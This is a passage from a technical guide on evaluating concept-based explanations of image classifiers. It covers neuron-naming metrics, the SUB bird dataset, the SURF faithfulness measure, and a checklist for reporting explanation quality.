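CoSy can also score a name that is too narrow as highly as the correct one. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and dogs appear in 2% of the control images. Generated images of spaniels would activate the unit more than the 98% of control images without dogs and, on average, more than half of the rest. The name "spaniel" would therefore have an AUC of 99%, the same as the correct name "dog". "Animal" would score much lower, because most generated animals would not be dogs.

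Looking at the images that activate the unit most has the reverse problem, because it can rule out a label that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. These images all show dogs, so "animal" fits them as well as "dog" does, while "spaniel" fits only half of them. The two checks therefore complement each other.

Some measures can detect both errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or doubling their number. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The others mostly failed on rare concepts. In the dog example, the IoU is 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "spaniel".

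Correlation did best in tests of the measures on units with known concepts. An analyst can estimate it from 90 well-chosen images per name, which would take an expert about 14 minutes to label at the 9 seconds per image estimated earlier. For 32 names, that is 7.2 hours, or 720 dollars.

High correlations are unlikely for single units. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the best of five naming methods had an average correlation of only 0.19 over two networks. Reader errors lowered this figure, and many units respond to several things that one short name cannot cover.

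### Seeing an attribute or guessing it from the class

Images in which an attribute does not match the class can expose a detector that only recognises the class.

For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated such images of birds, for example a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator asked for this directly tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures in parallel, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures where the predictions were similar. They gradually reduced this averaging, then discarded the second picture.

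For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which another model was most confident of seeing the new attribute. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and Bader and colleagues dropped the attributes and combinations that failed. The final set has 38,400 images of 33 species, with 32 attributes in 768 combinations. (The 45 attributes in the paper's abstract are the candidates before the human check.)

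The table shows results for the 17 attributes that concept bottleneck models usually learn. The concept embedding model is a variant that represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number.

| Predictor | Marks the new attribute | Still marks the removed attribute | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
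| Bottleneck, independent training on image-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The people's score on real photographs is low because it compares labels for single photographs with the majority label for the species.

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model finds the new attribute less often than the 50% expected by chance. This is a poor baseline, and comparing the two columns is more informative, because a model that never marks anything would score 0% in the first column and look perfect in the second. The first two bottleneck models mark the old attribute more often than the new one, so they are probably guessing from the species. The concept embedding model marks the new attribute 3.6 times as often as the old one, so it does respond to the change.

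The artificial look of the generated pictures may explain some of the drop from real photographs. It is probably not the main cause, because Bader and colleagues used only species that a bird classifier always recognised in such pictures.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, and by half as much when a random area was blurred. This test differs from SUB, on which the model's result looks better. A blurred crown is still compatible with a blue jay, while a yellow crown is evidence against the crown's usual colour.

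The audit also suggests a cause. CUB's species-level labels match the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, often because the photograph does not show the attribute. A model that matches the species-level labels 95% of the time must therefore be predicting some attributes that the photograph does not show. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a model that scores each concept from one small patch. With species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to recognise the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%.

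An analyst working with mammograms probably cannot generate a set like SUB, but can use real exceptions for the same purpose. Experts can look for benign masses with a sign that usually means cancer, and for cancers without that sign. They can also mark where the sign appears, so that the analyst can compare the effect of blurring that area with the effect of blurring an area of the same size elsewhere.

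### Does the classifier use the concept?

In the brain-scan study, the detector read employment status from the network's activations, even though the network did not use that concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a detector's accuracy shows only how much information about the concept the activations contain.

Suppose a skin lesion classifier's last layer has two features, and the melanoma score is 3x₁ + 0x₂. A ruler in the picture raises x₂ by 1 and leaves x₁ unchanged. A detector can identify rulers perfectly from x₂, but adding a ruler never changes the score. If doctors include a ruler more often when they photograph suspicious lesions, the detector's output will even correlate with the melanoma score. To test whether a simple object such as a ruler affects the score, the analyst can paste it into images that lack it and compare the scores before and after.

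Most clinical signs are harder to add or remove, so the usual alternative is to test whether the explanation as a whole reproduces the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 conference, do this with a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It computes each class score from nothing but the explanation:

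ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image, and αᵢₖ is the importance the explanation gives this concept for class i. SURF compares the results with the classifier's real outputs using two measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the class scores. The second converts the scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, which gives a value between 0 (perfect) and 1.

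The probability error can be large even if the explanation picks the right class:

```
Classifier:           0.90   0.05   0.05
From explanation:     0.36   0.32   0.32

Error = (0.54 + 0.27 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.54
```

Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measure on explanations of known quality. Using the classifier's own last-layer weights as the explanation gave an error of 0. The error was 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the concept directions were also random. Two earlier measures failed this check. One gave random importances a perfect score because it ignored importances altogether. The other trained a small network to rebuild the activations, and one version of this measure rated completely random explanations above perfect ones.

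They then tested seven label-free methods on a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into the classes of Caltech-101, a collection of object pictures. Each method found five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD, which HU-MCD extends | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
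| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The last three are about as bad as a random explanation, or worse, when measured by the probability error. Results also varied on the other two tasks, estimating age from faces and predicting facial attributes. For age, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6. For attributes, three of the six methods tested did clearly better than chance. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

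These results may underrate some methods. CRAFT's explanation usually gives the right class, so its large error may come partly from the scale of its importances. If a method's importances show relative influence and are all too small, the class probabilities come out nearly equal, even if the concepts are in the right order. Allowing each method one scaling factor would show how much of the error comes from scale. SURF may also put most of the methods at a disadvantage because it tests them on every class, while they look for concepts in images of one class at a time. The measure still suits an analyst who wants to read the importances as contributions to a score.

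Many earlier studies instead deleted the most important concepts and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Kumar and Ahuja consider such tests unreliable. If a feature ranges from 5 to 15 in real images, setting it to 0 creates an activation that real images don't produce, rather than making the concept absent. The network's response may then have little to do with the concept. Blurring part of a bird has a similar problem, so it needs to be compared with blurring elsewhere. The choice of test can also change the conclusion. HU-MCD had looked more faithful than MCD in a deletion test, but SURF found it more faithful only when both used few concepts.

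SURF works only in the final layer, where the class scores are a weighted sum of the activations. It would also work with concept directions learned from labels if the explanation gives each direction a weight. A TCAV score can't serve as that weight because it only measures how often the concept's effect is positive.

For bottleneck models, the analyst can train a new linear classifier on the concept scores alone and compare its accuracy with the model's. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, the concept embedding model classified 76.9% of the birds correctly, while a classifier using only its concept scores reached 69.7%. When they trained the model on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. The model's extra accuracy came from information in its internal vectors that the concept scores do not show.

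### What to check and what to report

| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the concept | It finds few of the positive reference images |
| The detector responds to something else | Its false alarms have something in common, such as dark skin or one scanner |
| The detector guesses from the class | It fails on exceptions, or blurring the concept has no more effect than blurring elsewhere |
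| The name is too broad | Many images show the named concept but do not activate the unit |
| The name is too narrow | Many images activate the unit but do not show the named concept |
| The generator does not know the concept | An expert does not recognise it in the generated pictures |
| The classifier does not use the concept | Adding or removing it leaves the class score unchanged |
| The explanation leaves out too much | Scores computed from the concepts differ widely from the real ones |

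A reader can judge an explanation only if it comes with four pieces of information: the concept dataset, the base rates, the detectors' accuracy on target images, and the share of the prediction left unexplained. For explanations that add up to a class score, one way to calculate the last of these is

unexplained share = Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

The sums run over target images, y is the classifier's score for a class, ŷ is the score computed from the named concepts, and ȳ is the average of y. The share is 0% for a perfect explanation and exceeds 100% for one that predicts the scores less accurately than ȳ does. For comparison, the analyst should also calculate the share for as many random directions as there are named concepts, with weights fitted in the same way.

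The entries below are invented, for a melanoma classifier and the sign "blue-whitish veil".

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Concept dataset | Derm7pt, labelled by dermatology experts |
| Base rate | 20% in the concept dataset, 5% in target images |
| Positive target images found | 90 of 100 (84% to 96%) |
| Negative target images wrongly marked | 12 of 600 (1% to 3%) |
| Share of the melanoma score left unexplained, all concepts | 40%, against 75% with random directions |

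With the base rate in the table, a reader can work out that about 70% of the detector's marks on target images are correct.
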